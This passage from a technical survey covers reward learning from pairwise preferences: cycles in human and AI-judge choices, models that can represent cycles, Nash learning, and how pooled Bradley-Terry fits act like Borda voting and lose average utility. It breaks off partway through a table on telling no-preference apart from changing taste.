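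Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute that results like Tversky's show intransitive preferences. They mainly argue that a person whose preferences are transitive at every moment can still produce a cycle when their choices are averaged over time. Ana might rank three answers, from best to worst, as blunt, warm, bulleted in the morning; warm, bulleted, blunt at lunch; and bulleted, blunt, warm at night. If she compares each pair equally often at each of these times, she picks blunt over warm, warm over bulleted, and bulleted over blunt two times in three.

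Changing moods can explain only some cycles. Any single ranking makes one or two of the statements "blunt beats warm", "warm beats bulleted" and "bulleted beats blunt" true. So if Ana always has some consistent ranking in mind, the probabilities of the three statements add up to between 1 and 2. Three probabilities of two-thirds add up to exactly 2. Three of 80% add up to 2.4, so no mixture of rankings could produce them.

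Regenwetter and colleagues applied this kind of test to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies, and found many of the datasets compatible with transitive preferences. The test is lenient, since it accepts many cycles that violate weak stochastic transitivity, and passing it doesn't prove that anyone's preferences are transitive. Whether a personal reward model can fit Ana depends on which explanation is right. If her ranking changes with the time of day, a model that takes the time into account can fit her perfectly. But no score will fit her if she really does prefer each answer to the next in a circle, no matter how much information about the situation the model is given.

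### Three consistent people who form a cycle

Pooling people's choices can create a cycle even if nobody's preferences ever change, a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose Ana always ranks three answers, from best to worst, as blunt, warm, bulleted; Ben ranks them warm, bulleted, blunt; and Chloe ranks them bulleted, blunt, warm. A two-to-one majority then prefers blunt to warm (Ana and Chloe), warm to bulleted (Ana and Ben), and bulleted to blunt (Ben and Chloe).

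A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all nine votes gives all three answers the same score, because each wins three of the six votes it takes part in. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, while the true figure is 67%. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same numbers to show that no set of scores can reproduce the 67%, because the log-odds around the circle would have to add up to zero, and they add up to 3 × log 2, or about 2.1.

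The pooled scores predict individual votes no better than a coin toss. A model that could represent the cycle but had no information about who was voting would be right 67% of the time. Three separate Bradley-Terry models, one for each person, would get all nine votes right. The cycle adds no information about Ana, Ben or Chloe beyond their own rankings, and the remedy for personalisation is to find out who is choosing.

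Such cycles need a particular spread of opinion. If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or just under 6%. For a large crowd choosing at random, the chance is about 9%. The chance rises with the number of answers, but people's tastes usually overlap, which tends to lower it.

Dong and colleagues argue that a more detailed reward model exposes more of these cycles. A crude network may fail to distinguish two different answers and so give them the same score. A finer network removes that error but may expose a cycle that the cruder one missed. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail. This can't hold in every case, because a finer network can always leave the extra detail unused, so with unlimited data and perfect training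 it would fit at least as well. The extra error at finer levels presumably came from limited data or imperfect training.

### Cycles that come from slips

Noise can also produce cycles. Suppose Ana follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for the blunt, warm and bulleted answers, and compares each pair once. Her choices will form a cycle about 13% of the time, split equally between blunt over warm, warm over bulleted and bulleted over blunt, and the reverse. If she found all three answers equally good, each choice would be a coin toss and the total would be 25%.

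The model predicts these cycles, so they are not evidence against it. Averaging repeated comparisons would gradually remove them, except among answers that are equally good. A more flexible model that fitted them would be memorising Ana's slips. Counting cycles is therefore a poor test unless the count is compared with what noise would produce.

### What AI judges do

Researchers have made several such counts with AI judges, language models that compare two answers in place of a person. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares different chatbots' answers to the same instruction. They tested two judges on four sets of three chatbots, showed every pair of answers in both orders, and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on between 4.0% and 8.5% of instructions, with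 the highest rate for the three chatbots closest in quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the range was 21% to 23%, not far below the 25% expected if coin tosses decided each comparison.

Much of GPT-3.5-Turbo's inconsistency came from the order of the answers. On over 96% of instructions, swapping the answers flipped at least one of its three preferences. GPT-4-Turbo did far better, but it still produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference, so position bias can't be the only cause. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

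Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots once they averaged over all the instructions. The common practice of ranking chatbots by how often they beat one fixed opponent was still unreliable, since only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank whichever opponent was used. The researchers therefore compared every chatbot with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model. Although the model can't represent cycles, this method raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

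Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, counted cycles in sets of four answers to the same prompt. Depending on the judge, between 5% and 9% of the sets contained a cycle, compared with 62.5% for coin tosses. They attribute most of these cycles to random error, but this is more an assumption of their noise model than a finding, since they didn't test whether the same cycles came back when a judge repeated its comparisons. They also trained a chatbot on the judgements, which gave some indirect support. It scored 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark when they deleted the comparisons that caused cycles, 51.0 when they reversed comparisons, and 51.6 when they left the cycles in. This evidence is weak because scores varied by about 1 point between training runs.

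*ELSPR* (2025) reports a much larger figure, 67.96% non-transitivity in AI judges. This is the share of answers, out of seven per question, that belong to a cyclic group, and it can be high even when very few comparisons are wrong. If a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best, one of its 21 comparisons is wrong and 5 of the 35 possible sets of three form a cycle, yet all seven answers belong to the same cyclic group. The measure also counts a tie as a preference in both directions, which creates further groups. Filtering non-transitive preferences out of a judge's training data reduced the share from 64.28% to 50.50%, so the judge had learned some of its non-transitivity from the data.

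Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise could explain cycles. They had seven language models repeatedly compare every pair among 50 items, using four wordings of the question and both orders of the items. The four tasks were to judge which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. For each model and task, they measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared this with what a single ranking plus random noise would produce. The shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case, and it remained with wording and order fixed.

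They then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Under this mixture, the language model makes each comparison as if it first drew one of several rankings at random and then chose according to that ranking's scores, with some chance of a coin toss instead. On pairs left out of the fitting, the mixture usually predicted choices at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

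Not all of these rankings reflect values. A version of DeepSeek-R1 was confused about Denver, ranking it as the third-largest of the 50 cities in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, and as 41st in its main ranking. The result also contradicts Liu and colleagues less directly than it may seem to, because the tasks and models were different, and a judge can have both random lapses and a stable tendency to switch between rankings.

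### What is known about people

All the figures so far in this comparison of judges describe software, and Ana may be more or less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo. A direct test on people would have the same person judge all three pairs among three chatbot answers, several times each. Standard preference data can't replace this test, however much of it there is. OpenAI's contractors ranked the answers for InstructGPT, and a ranking can't contain a cycle, even if the contractor's choices pair by pair would have formed one. Most other datasets can't show a cycle either, because each answer appears in only one comparison.

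*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) explains how to split a table of comparisons into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder. With three answers, each answer's score is the sum of its log-odds against the other two, divided by three. The remainder is then the same for each step around the circle.

In Ana's earlier choices, blunt beat warm 73% of the time, warm beat bulleted 73%, and blunt beat bulleted only 75%. The log-odds are about 1, 1 and 1.1, which give scores of 0.7 for blunt, 0 for warm and −0.7 for bulleted, and leave a cyclic remainder of 0.3 at each step. Her preferences have a cyclic part even though they don't run in a circle. When Ana, Ben and Chloe's votes are pooled, the scores are all zero and only the cyclic part remains.

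*HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) treats the cyclic part of crowdsourced human comparisons as mainly noise and outliers, and uses it to find unreliable judgements. But Chawla and colleagues found structure in human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas. Their mixture gave 59% of the weight to a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, 26% to one that puts doctors and executives ahead of them, and 15% to a third. These choices came from a large crowd, so the rankings may well belong to different people. As with Ana, Ben and Chloe, this doesn't show that any one person was inconsistent.

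### Models that can represent a cycle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a reward model that can fit cycles, called the General Preference Model. In place of a single score, the network gives each answer a list of numbers, known as an embedding. In the simplest version there are two numbers, which mark a point on a plane. If answer A is at (a₁, a₂) and answer B at (b₁, b₂), the log-odds of preferring A to B are

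a₁ × b₂ − a₂ × b₁

The score is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping A and B changes only its sign, so the chances of A beating B and of B beating A always add up to 100%. Geometrically, the score is the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from A round to B. Each answer therefore beats those less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those less than half a turn behind.

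Placing blunt, warm and bulleted a third of a turn apart, each about 0.89 from the centre, reproduces the cycle of Ana, Ben and Chloe. The log-odds of each answer against the next are then 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.87, or 0.69, a probability of 67%. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the second number is 1 for every answer, so the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, the gap between two ordinary scores.

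The full model adds up the results from several planes, with weights that depend on the prompt. With enough planes, it can match any set of pairwise probabilities. It also takes little compute to run. To compare ten drafts, the network processes each draft once, while a network that processes two answers together, which can also represent cycles, has to process all 45 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on artificial cycles they built from ratings of answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. Any single score can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle of three. The results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show whether real preferences contain such cycles.

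On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the new model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% when built on a small language model and from 90.6% to 91.9% when built on a larger one. The results from using it to train a chatbot were less clear. In one comparison, the chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 42.1% to 45.6%, but its answers also became about 17% longer. After a correction for length, its win rate was 36.1%, against 40.0% for the chatbot trained with Bradley-Terry scores.

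*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in the General Preference Model. Suppose the blunt, warm and bulleted answers form a cycle, and a fourth answer is better than all three. The model can't represent this on a single plane, because an answer can only beat those less than half a turn ahead of it, and the members of a cycle surround the centre. Adding planes helps, but the paper proves that for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle for which the model can't represent an answer that beats every member.

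Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model gives each answer both an ordinary score and an embedding, and adds the two effects together:

log-odds of A over B = (score of A − score of B) + cyclic term for A and B

The cyclic term has the same form as in the General Preference Model. The researchers limit its size, so an answer with a high enough score beats every member of a cycle, however complicated the cycle is. In tests on artificial data with one clear winner and a cycle among the rest, the hybrid learned faster than the General Preference Model and ended up more accurate.

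On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the first benchmark, the differences were small. With the larger language model, Bradley-Terry scored 70.10%, the General Preference Model 70.08% and the hybrid 70.95%. Removing one of the hybrid's design features in a different configuration raised its score to 71.25%, so its lead of less than one point may reflect such details as much as any ability to represent cycles. The theory behind the hybrid requires its embeddings to average to zero. In the trained model they didn't, which suggests that the cyclic term also picked up some ordinary differences in quality.

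### Looking for a policy that nothing beats

A model that represents cycles creates a new problem, because there may be no best answer for a policy to aim at. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the goal of a high score with the goal of not losing. To compare two policies, draw an answer from each, find the probability that a person prefers the first, and average over prompts and answers. The method looks for the policy whose result against its strongest rival is as good as possible:

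choose the policy that maximises the minimum, over all rival policies, of P(policy beats rival)

In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. Either side could copy the other's policy and win half the time, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival.

In the pooled votes of Ana, Ben and Chloe, a policy that always writes the blunt answer loses 67% of the time to one that always writes the bulleted answer. The Nash policy writes each answer a third of the time. Against a rival that always writes the blunt answer, it wins 50% of the time when it writes the blunt answer, 33% when it writes the warm one and 67% when it writes the bulleted one, for an average of 50%. Ordinary RLHF would do nothing useful here, because the Bradley-Terry scores are all equal and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy keeps it there. If that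 policy wrote the blunt answer 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the bulleted answer would beat it 62% of the time.

*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) connects this idea with voting theory. An answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote is a Condorcet winner, but one may not exist. If the policy can choose at random, there is always a mixture of answers that no rival beats on average, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Heymann also describes a simple process, due to Brandl and Brandt, that finds one without calculating scores. It starts with an urn of balls, each labelled with an answer. At each step, two balls are drawn and a random user chooses the better answer. The losing ball is relabelled with the winning answer, and both go back in the urn. Occasionally, a ball is relabelled at random. Under certain technical conditions, the average mix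 in the urn approaches the maximal lottery.

Training a language model works similarly, with the policy playing against itself. In each round, it writes several answers, a preference model estimates how often each would beat the policy's current output, and training makes the frequent winners more likely. When the blunt answer is common, the bulleted one becomes more likely. Once the bulleted one is common, the warm one becomes more likely, and so on around the circle. The theory therefore guarantees that the average of the policies from all the rounds approaches the equilibrium, but not that the latest policy does. Huang and colleagues adjust the procedure by ignoring the cyclic term in the first round and phasing it in later. With the smaller preference model, and another language model as the judge, their chatbot won 46.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 40.9% for one trained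 by self-play on Bradley-Terry preferences.

Nash learning uses only how often one answer beats another, not by how much, and the next section discusses how this can lower average utility. A more basic problem for personalisation is that it looks for a policy that does well on the pooled preferences of a group. Ana, Ben and Chloe each get their favourite answer a third of the time and their least favourite just as often, even though each of them has a consistent ranking. Heymann's version reduces this problem by letting the policy depend on information about the user. If that information is enough to identify Ana, the policy that no other policy can beat always gives her the blunt answer.

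## Fitting one utility to many people

When Ana, Ben and Chloe's votes formed a cycle, the pooled fit gave all three answers the same score. Disagreements are rarely so evenly balanced, so a pooled fit usually ranks some answers above others. The ranking follows a voting rule from the eighteenth century, even if the developers would not have chosen it.

### The pooled fit as an election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda's voting rule, which gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

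Suppose 60% of people rank the three answers as Ana does (blunt, warm, bulleted), the other 40% rank them as Ben does (warm, bulleted, blunt), and everyone always chooses the answer they rank higher. The blunt answer would beat either of the others in a majority vote. The table shows what happens when developers compare all three pairs equally often and set the bulleted answer's score to zero.

| Answer | Results against the other two | Borda count | Fitted score |
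|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 40% against blunt, 100% against bulleted | 70% | 1.55 |
| Blunt | 60% against warm, 60% against bulleted | 60% | 1.24 |
| Bulleted | 40% against blunt, 0% against warm | 20% | 0 |

The fit ranks the warm answer first and predicts that 58% of people prefer it to the blunt one, when the true figure is 40%. The fit matches each answer's expected wins to its actual wins, and expected wins rise with the score, so the answer with the most wins must have the highest score, no matter which answers it beat. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to Zermelo's work on ranking chess players.

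Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the theorem for unlimited data, with every pair equally likely to come up and a separate score for every answer. Halpern and colleagues' more general version allows some answers to come up more often than others, provided that developers draw both answers in a pair independently from the same source, such as one policy's output. The random rival in the Borda count then comes from that source. The theorem doesn't cover a dataset in which one answer in each pair is an edited version of the other.

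The warm answer is a defensible choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40 people rank the blunt answer last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, and note the usual criticism that it can reward bland answers. Pooling favours the majority's choice when there are only two answers to compare, but when a third is available, a compromise that partly satisfies everyone can win.

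Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with summaries. A third of users value short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, another third at 4, 1 and 0, and the last third at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, while medium ones average 1. Yet the medium summary has the highest Borda count, because it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. Despite the tiny margin, a policy that is optimised strongly enough for the scores will still write medium summaries for everyone.

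Borda's rule also rewards lying. If the 60 people who share Ana's ranking pretended to prefer the bulleted answer to the warm one, the warm answer's Borda count would fall to 40% and the blunt one would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks for rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random. Paid contractors probably have little reason to lie, but users who care about how a chatbot discusses politics might. A personal reward model largely avoids the problem, because a user who lied to it would mostly make their own answers worse.

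### How the drafts change the winner

The warm answer ranks first because everyone prefers it to the bulleted one. It has the highest Borda count if bulleted answers make up more than 20% of the drafts, and the blunt answer has the highest if they make up less. A developer could therefore change the winner by telling the policy to use fewer bullet points when it writes drafts for comparison, even if nobody's preferences changed.

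Paraphrases have a similar effect. Suppose three rewordings of the warm answer are added to the original three answers, and people find all four warm versions equally good. Each warm version now wins 58% of its comparisons, because it is often compared with another warm version and wins only half of those comparisons. The blunt answer still wins 60% and moves into first place. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-duplicates, so the number of versions of an answer in the data may reflect the model that wrote them more than what people like. They describe a remedy that gives an answer less weight the more similar answers there are in the data. To use it, developers have to decide when two answers count as similar.

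Shirali and colleagues show that a small change in how often each answer appears among the drafts can change which answer a pooled fit ranks higher. In their example, half the users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility. When the third answer makes up 2% of the drafts and the other two are equally common, the pooled fit ranks the second answer above the first, but when the third answer's share rises to 4%, that order reverses. More data wouldn't help, because the example already assumes an unlimited amount.

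They found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each of the four possible replies, then calculated the Borda counts. A middling reply that no group liked best won, and a moderate change in how often each reply came up as a rival produced a different winner. The respondents never compared the replies in pairs, so this is a simulation based on real opinions.

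### People who care more than others

Instead of counting wins, one could choose the answer with the highest average utility. The two methods can give very different results when a minority cares much more than the majority. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example that can be adapted to the job-hunting answers. Suppose 70% of users prefer the blunt answer by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer the warm one by 10. On average, the warm answer is better by 2.3 units. But the first group picks the blunt answer 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so the blunt answer wins 51% of all comparisons and gets the higher score. Raising the minority's preference from 10 units to 1,000 would barely change the win rate, because they already pick the warm answer almost every time.

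Aouad and colleagues also worked out how much influence each user has when utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features and the feature gaps between answers follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit then points in the same direction as a weighted average of the users' tastes. Each user's weight depends on how unpredictable their choices are, which for a single pair is measured by p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the user picks the first answer. This is 0.25 for a user equally likely to pick either answer and about 0.01 for one who picks the same answer 99% of the time. A user with stronger feelings has larger utilities but a smaller weight, so beyond a certain point stronger feelings add almost no influence.

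Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where this could do harm. A company trains a chatbot to advise American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which saves most users a little time but may deprive a few of the chance to go to college.

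Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fit can go wrong even when the majority and the average agree. The 60-40 example can illustrate this. Suppose people like Ana value the blunt, warm and bulleted answers at 10, 1 and 0, and people like Ben value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4. For every pair, the majority prefers the answer with the higher average, yet the fit ranks the warm answer first.

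The fit ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and all follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution. Ana's taste for brevity breaks this condition because it raises her utility for every short answer. In general, no method can determine the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons alone, because populations with different averages can make identical choices.

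Average utility also has problems as a target. It gives more weight to people with stronger preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Bradley-Terry model also treats consistency as strength of preference, so if Ana read more carefully than Ben, she would count for more in the average even if her preferences were no stronger.

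The clearest evidence that pooling matters in real data comes from a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on the two combined, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The pooled model was a compromise between the two standards, which neither set of instructions had asked for. It scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of the jailbreaks, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 52% for the model trained on helpfulness. But on ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with an accuracy of about 50%, while the pooled model reached 68%.

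### How much average utility a method can lose

If developers can't find the best average exactly, they may still get close. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the shortfall with a quantity called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility ÷ average utility of the trained policy

Distortion describes the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means users might get only a quarter of the average utility they could have had.

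To compare people, Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model and picks answer A over answer B with probability σ(c × (utility of A − utility of B)). The higher c is, the more reliably choices follow utility. If c is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

When each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

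(c ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−c)) ÷ (1 − e^(−c))

This is about 2.5 when c is 5, and very close to c ÷ 2 for larger values. The proof constructs a population whose best answer can't be identified from single comparisons. Suppose c is 5 and there are many answers, one of which is special. About 2.5% of users value the special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. With these values, every comparison splits 50-50, so no number of single comparisons can identify the special answer, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

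If each user made several comparisons, a method could look for people who always pick the same answer. Standard training and Nash learning don't use this information, so the limit applies to them however many comparisons each user makes.

Nash learning achieves the limit exactly. Its policy wins at least half its comparisons even against the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that if one policy wins at least half its comparisons against another, the other's average utility can be higher by at most the factor above.

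Standard training does worse. Without a constraint that keeps it near its starting point, the policy ends up always writing the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues showed that the distortion is then at least about c when c is large, with an upper bound that grows with c². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowered that upper bound to exactly twice the limit, or about 5.1 when c is 5. The same results apply to Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots with a pooled Bradley-Terry fit, so its top chatbot could in principle be much less useful to the average user than one further down the list.

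In practice, developers do hold the policy near its starting point, and this makes the worst case much worse.

| Method | Worst-case distortion with no limit on how far the policy moves | Worst-case distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About c ÷ 2 | About c ÷ 2 |
| Nash learning | About c ÷ 2 | About c ÷ 2 |
| Standard training (RLHF or DPO) | About c | Grows exponentially with c |

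The three answers can also illustrate the exponential case. Let c be 10, and suppose nearly everyone values the bulleted answer at 1, the blunt one at 0.1 and the warm one at 0. Two people in 10,000 value the warm answer at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all the comparisons set the blunt or the warm answer against the bulleted one, and both nearly always lose. The blunt answer's few wins come from ordinary users' slips, while the warm answer gets enough extra wins from its two enthusiasts to come out slightly ahead. But the starting policy almost never writes bulleted answers, and the limit prevents training from making them common. Training therefore favours the warm answer over the blunt one, even though the warm answer's average utility is about 500 times lower.

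The example depends on an unusual mismatch, in which the policy hardly ever writes the answer that dominates the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues acknowledged this and left open what happens without it. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues offered an answer in 2026 in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers. The 2026 paper studied a version of standard training that caps the reward scores, and found that the distortion in a representative case is proportional to c × B, apart from logarithmic factors. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency under the starting policy. If the ratio never exceeds ten, B can be as low as 2.3. If the two frequencies match, the distortion is proportional to c, the best possible up to a constant factor.

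*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that standard training doesn't usually break down just because users differ, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of their own policy's drafts, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but less so for anyone who trains against a reward model that somebody else built from other models' answers. A distortion proportional to c is also a weak guarantee, because even the best method can lose more than half the attainable average utility when c is 5.

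A policy can also do well on average and still serve Ben badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population and doesn't carry over to groups within it. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would solve this, but people belong to several groups at once, so ten groups could require 1,024 policies, each trained on a small share of the data.

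### Counting picks instead of fitting probabilities

Aouad and colleagues propose a small change to the loss that gets closer to the average without tracking users. The usual loss rewards a model for matching the probability of each choice. Their Sign estimator counts only how often the person picked the higher-scoring answer. In the 60-40 example, the order blunt, warm, bulleted matches 220 of every 300 choices and the Borda ranking matches 200, so the Sign estimator puts the blunt answer first.

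Choosing the scores that agree with the most votes recovers the order of average utilities if people's tastes are symmetric around the average, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. With this symmetry, votes split 50-50 when two answers have equal averages. When one average is higher, that answer wins more than half the votes, so the majority on each pair shows which average is higher. The number of agreements is hard to optimise directly because a small change in the scores usually leaves it unchanged, so the researchers use a smooth curve and gradually sharpen it during training.

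The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated users, each played by GPT-4o-mini using a summary of a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. The simulated users stated how likely they were to prefer each answer in 43,834 pairs. From these probabilities, the researchers inferred each user's weights on 2,880 features of an answer, then averaged them across users to get the population's true average weights. They measured error as the angle between the estimated and true average weights, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The error was 63° for the standard fit and 41° for the Sign estimator. The standard fit disagreed with the true average on 12% of pairs, and the Sign estimator on 8%.

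The improvement is substantial, and it didn't require perfectly symmetric tastes. Aouad and colleagues also tried sorting users into groups and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each. Two groups did better than a single pooled fit, three or five did worse than two, and the Sign estimator did best. However, each simulated user had made only five comparisons, which is very little information for sorting people. One language model also simulated all 200 users, so their preferences may differ from each other less, or in different ways, than those of 200 real people would.

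The Sign estimator doesn't solve the problem of a passionate minority. In the example where 30% of users care ten times as much as the rest, tastes aren't symmetric, and the Sign estimator would also choose the blunt answer because it still wins 51% of the comparisons.

### Voting axioms and practical success

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a group decision, judges voting rules by whether they meet basic requirements called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of these to reward models:

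- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers A to B, A must rank above B.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to represent it, the result must be that ranking.

A pooled fit with a separate score for each answer satisfies Pareto optimality, as the Borda rule does. It fails pairwise majority consistency in the 60-40 example, where the majority preference on every pair matches the ranking blunt, warm, bulleted. Real reward models don't have a separate score for each answer. Ge and colleagues studied models that compute scores as a weighted sum of fixed features, and proved that the Bradley-Terry fit can violate both axioms in this setting.

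A model can rank B above A even when everybody prefers A. The proof uses two almost identical answers, along with others that differ much more. The model has only two weights, and fitting them to the large differences happens to put the near-identical pair in the wrong order. Correcting that order would lose more accuracy elsewhere than it would gain. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended this result to richer kinds of reward model. These results show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. Ge and colleagues designed another rule that satisfies both axioms, but they presented it as a theoretical proposal and didn't train a chatbot with it.

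Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point to the common practice of having one person judge each pair as a possible explanation for why standard training works so well despite violating such basic requirements. They proved that if each pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one judge, the Bradley-Terry fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency and gives the highest score to any answer that beats all the others. With one vote per pair, an answer's Borda count is the number of rivals it beats, so an answer that beats them all must come first.

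In this theorem, the majority for each pair is a single person's vote. Suppose three people, drawn at random from the 60-40 population, each judge one of the three pairs. The blunt answer wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and the warm answer wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the votes form a cycle and the scores are equal. The fit follows the votes that developers collected, but it is still slightly more likely to favour the warm answer, although most people prefer the blunt one. A reward model also learns from thousands of similar prompts. Across those prompts it would encounter the 60-40 split again, and would probably go back to ranking by Borda count.

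Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental". They recommend keeping only the majority's choice before fitting the model if several people judge each pair. The fitted model then ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote (the Copeland rule). It satisfies both axioms as long as each answer can have its own score. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already reduce votes to majorities. In the 60-40 example, this ranks the blunt answer first, so people like Ben always get their least favourite answer.

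A simpler explanation for the success of standard training is that people agree about many comparisons, such as between a clear answer and a confused one, and every sensible voting rule gives the same result when voters agree. The usual chatbot tests also measure what a pool of raters prefers overall, so a policy can do well on them while serving a large minority badly.

Xiao and colleagues also question whether a policy should favour a single winner, since it can give different answers on different occasions. If 60% of people prefer the blunt answer to the warm one, they suggest the policy could write the blunt answer 60% of the time and the warm one 40%. This is fairer to the minority, but because the choice still doesn't depend on who is asking, only 52% of users would get the answer they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if the policy always wrote the blunt one.

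## What a choice between two answers cannot reveal

A policy with information about who was asking could please both Ana and Ben, but whether developers can build one depends on their data. Some facts about users can't be inferred from pairwise comparisons, even if developers collect more of the same kind. Statisticians call a fact *identifiable* if an unlimited amount of a given kind of data would determine it.

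### Two populations with the same data

Suppose 10,000 people each compare the blunt answer with the warm one once, and 5,000 pick each answer. Perhaps nobody cares and everyone picked at random, or perhaps half always prefer the blunt answer and half the warm one. The data are the same either way. Personalising gains nothing in the first case, but in the second it raises the share of people who get the answer they prefer from 50% to 100%.

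Asking the same people again next week would show whether they have fixed tastes or don't care which answer they choose. Half of them would switch if nobody cared, and none would switch if their tastes were fixed.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a formula. For each person, take the chance of picking the blunt answer minus the chance of picking the warm one. The variance of this number across people, τ, measures lasting disagreement, and

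how often two people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves = τ ÷ 2

With fixed and opposite tastes, the two rates are 50% and 0%, so τ is 1. If people have a lasting favourite but pick it only 80% of the time, the rates are 50% and 32%, and τ is 0.36. Developers can average both rates over many pairs of answers, so no single pair needs many judges. The formula assumes that a person's two picks are independent once their taste is accounted for. If Ana repeats her first pick from memory, any mistake in that pick will look like a lasting preference.

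Repeating a comparison can't distinguish people who have no preference from people whose preference changes from day to day, since both switch answers half the time. Adding a "no preference" button can separate the two groups.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | Would press "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
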